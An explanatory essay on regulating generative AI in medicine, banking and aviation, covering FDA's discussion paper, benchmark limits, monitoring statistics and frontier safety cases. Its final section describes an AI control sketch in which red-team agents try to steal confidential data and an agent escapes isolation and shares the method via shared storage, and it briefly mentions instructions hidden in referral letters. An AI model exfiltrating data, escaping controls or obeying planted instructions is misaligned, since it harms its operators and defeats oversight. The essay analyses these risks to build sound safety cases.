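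The tool may also write a different draft each time it examines the same X-ray. Let q(x) be the chance of a serious error in a draft for X-ray x. The performance claim is about the average of q(x) over all patients, and an average of 2% could describe two different tools. One always fails on the same 2% of patients, while the other fails 2% of the time on every patient. Comparing two drafts of each X-ray would expose nearly all of the second tool's errors but none of the first tool's. Testers can tell the tools apart by running each X-ray several times, but these repeats don't make up for having too few patients.

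Open-ended inputs also make a performance floor harder to establish, because performance has to be averaged over a population of cases. Engineers can describe a population of chest X-rays, but if the radiologist can also type requests, such as "compare this with 2019" or "what should I tell the family?", nobody knows in advance what the population of requests will be.

For the fail-safe argument, the natural safe state is to produce no draft and let the radiologist write the report. But a fluent, wrong draft triggers no fallback, just like a confident, wrong answer from the retina classifier. An agent's failures are also harder to list. An agent that takes eight steps with ten tools can use them in 100 million different sequences, and an untested sequence may do harm even if every tool works. A tool that reads referral letters is also a security risk, because it can pick up instructions that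 somebody has hidden in them.

Finally, many manufacturers will build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, from another company. If that company replaces the model, the hospital's tool may change overnight even though its manufacturer has done nothing. Deliberate tuning can also change performance considerably. *SimonMed to Showcase Advances in AI-Powered Fracture Detection and Automated Radiology Reporting*, a press release from the US imaging company SimonMed in Business News This Week, reports that further training on the company's own X-rays raised one report generator's sensitivity for lung nodules from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. These are the company's own figures, but an 18-percentage-point gap suggests that evidence about a foundation model is a poor guide to a product built on it.

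### FDA's discussion paper

FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. FDA's summary page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether FDA would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that FDA almost certainly would need them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the paper's ideas for review before sale fit existing processes and only its ideas for monitoring may need new powers.

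Formal rules may be a long way off. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, FDA set policy through individual decisions.

There are few decisions to learn from so far. A US health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics, a consultancy, describes the product as holding a conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol works underneath, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative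 AI device. The design follows a familiar principle, since engineers can verify a fixed protocol by conventional means.

#### Two axes of risk

FDA suggests judging each function by what it does and by how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. There are four levels of function: giving information that does not direct the user, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe. Innolitics describes several of FDA's examples.

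| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust a background insulin dose |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a chatbot can begin with general information and gradually move to telling the patient what to do. It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as harm, so a manufacturer could not make a chatbot look safe by having it send every patient to hospital.

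Some functions, such as the X-ray tool's, can be hard to place on FDA's grid. The tool only gives information, and the specialist who receives it can look at the same image. But a missed collapsed lung could kill, and the mammography experiment described earlier suggests that a wrong draft would influence some radiologists. According to the law firm WSGR, FDA accepts that even non-directive information can carry significant risk if users cannot check it. Covington notes that FDA has not said how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

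#### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

FDA's central idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and face further checks later, but no one tests them on every case they might see. FDA calls its version competency assessment and would apply it to the finished device, not to the foundation model alone.

The assessment would begin with benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test questions and cases. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended scope, and admitting uncertainty. Four cover clinical proficiency, including dose calculations and communication. Two test whether the device copes with rephrased questions and different groups of patients, and the last applies only to agents. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses: a foundation model may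 have seen the questions in training, and the cases may not represent real patients.

Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods:

- running the device on records of real patients
- running it silently in a clinic, with its output hidden from staff
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

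FDA says that some devices might not need a prospective study. Where there is no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician in practice. For the X-ray tool, the right comparison may be between radiologists working with and without the drafts. WSGR reports that FDA recognises that a study could assess the human and the AI together as a team.

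Sample size is an open question, and Lenz expects it to be a major difficulty. By the 3/n bound, showing that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error requires 3,000 drafts with no serious errors. An expert who spent five minutes on each draft would need 250 hours to check them.

FDA appears willing to let a language model do some of the checking if the model is independent and qualified. Innolitics favours this, and suggests that people annotate 1,000 draft reports to train a language model to judge the rest of a set of 10,000. If 0.5% of the drafts contain a serious error, the 1,000 annotated drafts will include about five. Even if the model finds all five in a fair test, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It might also flag 2% of good drafts, adding about 200 false alarms to the 50 real errors in the full set. People could weed out the false alarms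 quickly, but they would need to find many more real errors to know how often the model misses one.

Lenz points out that manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from the requirements for the device, but FDA's paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. In the X-ray example, before any test can show that the tool is good enough, somebody has to decide that omitting a collapsed lung is unacceptable but writing a clumsy sentence is acceptable.

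### Do exam scores predict conduct?

Doctors' exam scores are useful information for patients. Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, followed nearly 7,000 newly trained US hospital doctors. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors had no significant relationship with deaths.

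The evidence for language models is less encouraging. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the three language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that did not use them. Users often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions. Neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The finding about simulated patients matters for the FDA's plans because, according to WSGR, the agency is considering virtual patients for automated testing.

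Small changes to the exam can also lower a model's score. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". The scores of six models fell by between about 9 and 38 percentage points. A doctor who knew why the original answer was right would probably cope better, although the researchers did not test doctors.

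Newer models have overtaken those used in both studies, and may ask better questions and reason more reliably. But higher scores would not show whether scores predict conduct. Gray and colleagues could test this for doctors because thousands of them had both an exam score and a record of their patients' outcomes. If FDA has authorised no generative devices, nobody can yet run the same test on them.

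Testing a model also differs from licensing a doctor in other ways. A person who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly tell left from right, so a correct answer to a hard exam question is indirect evidence that they can do easier tasks. It is weaker evidence for a model, whose abilities can be more uneven. A fault in a widely used tool also affects every hospital that uses it on the same day, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Finally, a supplier can replace a model after it has been tested, but a doctor is still the same person after the exam.

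FDA proposes to use clinical confirmation as well as benchmarks, which addresses part of this criticism. Exams are still useful for rejecting a device, because one that recommends a dangerous dose in an exam will probably do so in a clinic. Given the studies, passing an exam is a much weaker reason to accept a device.

### Monitoring, suppliers and agents

FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. Manufacturers could rerun benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells services to the companies that would benefit, argues strongly that FDA should accept the added uncertainty. A study before sale covers only one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

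Monitoring may be slow to detect rare errors. Suppose hospitals sign 200,000 reports a year that the tool drafted, and independent radiologists check 2,000 of them. If one in 1,000 signed reports contains a serious error, the reviewers expect to find two. To avoid frequent false alarms, they investigate only if they find at least six. If the error rate triples, there is still about a 45% chance that they find fewer than six. In that year, about 600 patients would have a seriously wrong report instead of 200.

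The FDA has previously suggested that evidence collected after a product goes on sale could make up for gaps in the evidence collected before. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. However, according to MedTech Dive, it has included generative AI products in a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies are exempt from the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use.

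For foundation models, FDA suggests voluntary "master files". The developer would confidentially give FDA information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement, which lets a company that makes gel capsules keep its recipe secret from the drug makers who buy them. But a capsule has a narrower function and a more stable composition than a foundation model. FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose information. Even with a master file, a device maker would still have to show that the finished product works.

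The commitment to announce updates may be the most valuable part. A manufacturer could also rerun a fixed set of X-rays every night, as Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024, and investigate any change in the drafts. This would probably reveal a replaced model within a day, but it would not show that the new model is safe on other X-rays.

Agents need additional tests because their mistakes accumulate. Suppose the X-ray tool becomes an agent that also looks up earlier scans, orders a follow-up and writes to the patient, in 20 steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the agent completes the whole task correctly only 82% of the time. FDA would test whether an agent plans safely, detects tool failures and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Engineers can check the approval step without understanding the model if separate software blocks the order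 until a doctor approves it. FDA has not proposed a distinct framework for agents, and asks whether they need extra oversight.

### The comments

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments and describes widely differing advice. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

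In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It fears that two reviewers could place the same device differently, and that a small difference in placement could greatly increase the requirements. Manufacturers might then design products to stay just inside a category instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. FDA is concerned that patients often cannot recognise a wrong answer, and the study by Bean and colleagues partly supports this.

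The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests that cover the specific tasks a device is meant to perform and identify where the device is unreliable. This fits the evidence that a model can pass an exam and still fail with real users. But a list of tasks covers only what the manufacturer expects, and people will ask a conversational device for other things, so FDA's tests of whether a device stays within its scope would still be necessary.

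Similar disagreements appeared in earlier consultations. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. MedTech Dive reported that when FDA asked separately about monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring, and companies opposed new requirements.

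Congress may settle some of this. Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill that would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December (ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*).

### Banks and aircraft

US bank supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk, although they plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. Banks may still use these systems, subject to the law against unsafe or unsound practices. The PRA's principles in the UK do not exclude them.

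The usual bank methods do not fit a language model that summarises loan applications, because it makes no forecast to compare with a later outcome. A summary that leaves out a second mortgage may contribute to a default three years later, but by then nobody can separate its effect from everything else that happened. The bank can still check parts of the output, for example by using ordinary code to compare every figure in the summary with the application. If an agent makes payments, the bank can set a spending limit in separate software and test whether the limit holds without evaluating the model.

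EASA's Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI to its guidance, but large language models remain a subject of study. The difference has some technical basis. A reinforcement-learning model that controls an aircraft's speed receives a fixed set of measurements, so engineers can define its operational design domain and run the model in a simulator. A reviewer can read the rules of a symbolic system. The operational design domain of a language model that answers pilots' questions would have to describe everything a pilot might type or say. A manufacturer could avoid this by allowing the model only to find and display passages from the approved manual. Any text on the screen would then be correct, and the model could fail only by missing a passage or showing an irrelevant one.

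### Safety cases for the most capable models

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These models have no single intended use, so the cases usually concern one kind of severe harm at a time. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a company wants to show that an AI agent it uses internally will not send confidential data outside the company. Because the sketch does not assume that the agent is trustworthy, a red team builds versions of it that deliberately try to steal data, and the company measures how often its controls stop them.

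The top-level claim might be that theft is acceptably unlikely during a year of use. It depends on three sub-claims:

- the red team's agents were as good at stealing data as the real agent could be
- the controls work at least as well in use as they did in the test
- the company extrapolated cautiously from the test results to a year of use.

Suppose the controls stopped all 300 attempts in the test. The 3/n bound puts the chance of success below 1% per attempt. If the real agent made 100 independent attempts in a year and the company let it continue after catching an attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded could be as high as 63%. If the company instead shuts the agent down after the first attempt it catches, the agent can succeed only if its first attempt goes undetected, so the bound remains about 1%.

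Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, and no safety case with sub-claims like these could come close to showing that a system meets it.

The sub-claim about controls can fail even during a test. Suppose a company tests the hacking ability of 1,000 agents and believes it has isolated each one from the internet and from the others. If all the agents can write to one storage folder, an agent that finds a way onto the internet can pass the method to the rest. Treating the agents as 1,000 separate risks would then be the same mistake as treating two computers in one overheating bay as independent. Because the test itself could cause harm, a safety case has to begin before the company releases the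 model.

Critics doubt that safety cases would reveal such weaknesses. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

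Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping such documents, in a shorter form and under the name "risk cases". Supporters have since tried to build the search for contrary evidence into the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby asked developers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the claim that agents are isolated, a defeater might be that two of them can write to the same storage, which an engineer can investigate in an afternoon.

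Searching for defeaters is a good answer to the objection as far as the method goes, but the people searching may still work for a company that wants to finish training or release a model. Aviation and banking deal with this conflict of interest by giving someone else the power to refuse, either an authority or an independent reviewer inside the bank. A developer's safety case would be more convincing if outsiders could choose the attacks, see the failed tests and stop the work when a sub-claim proved false.
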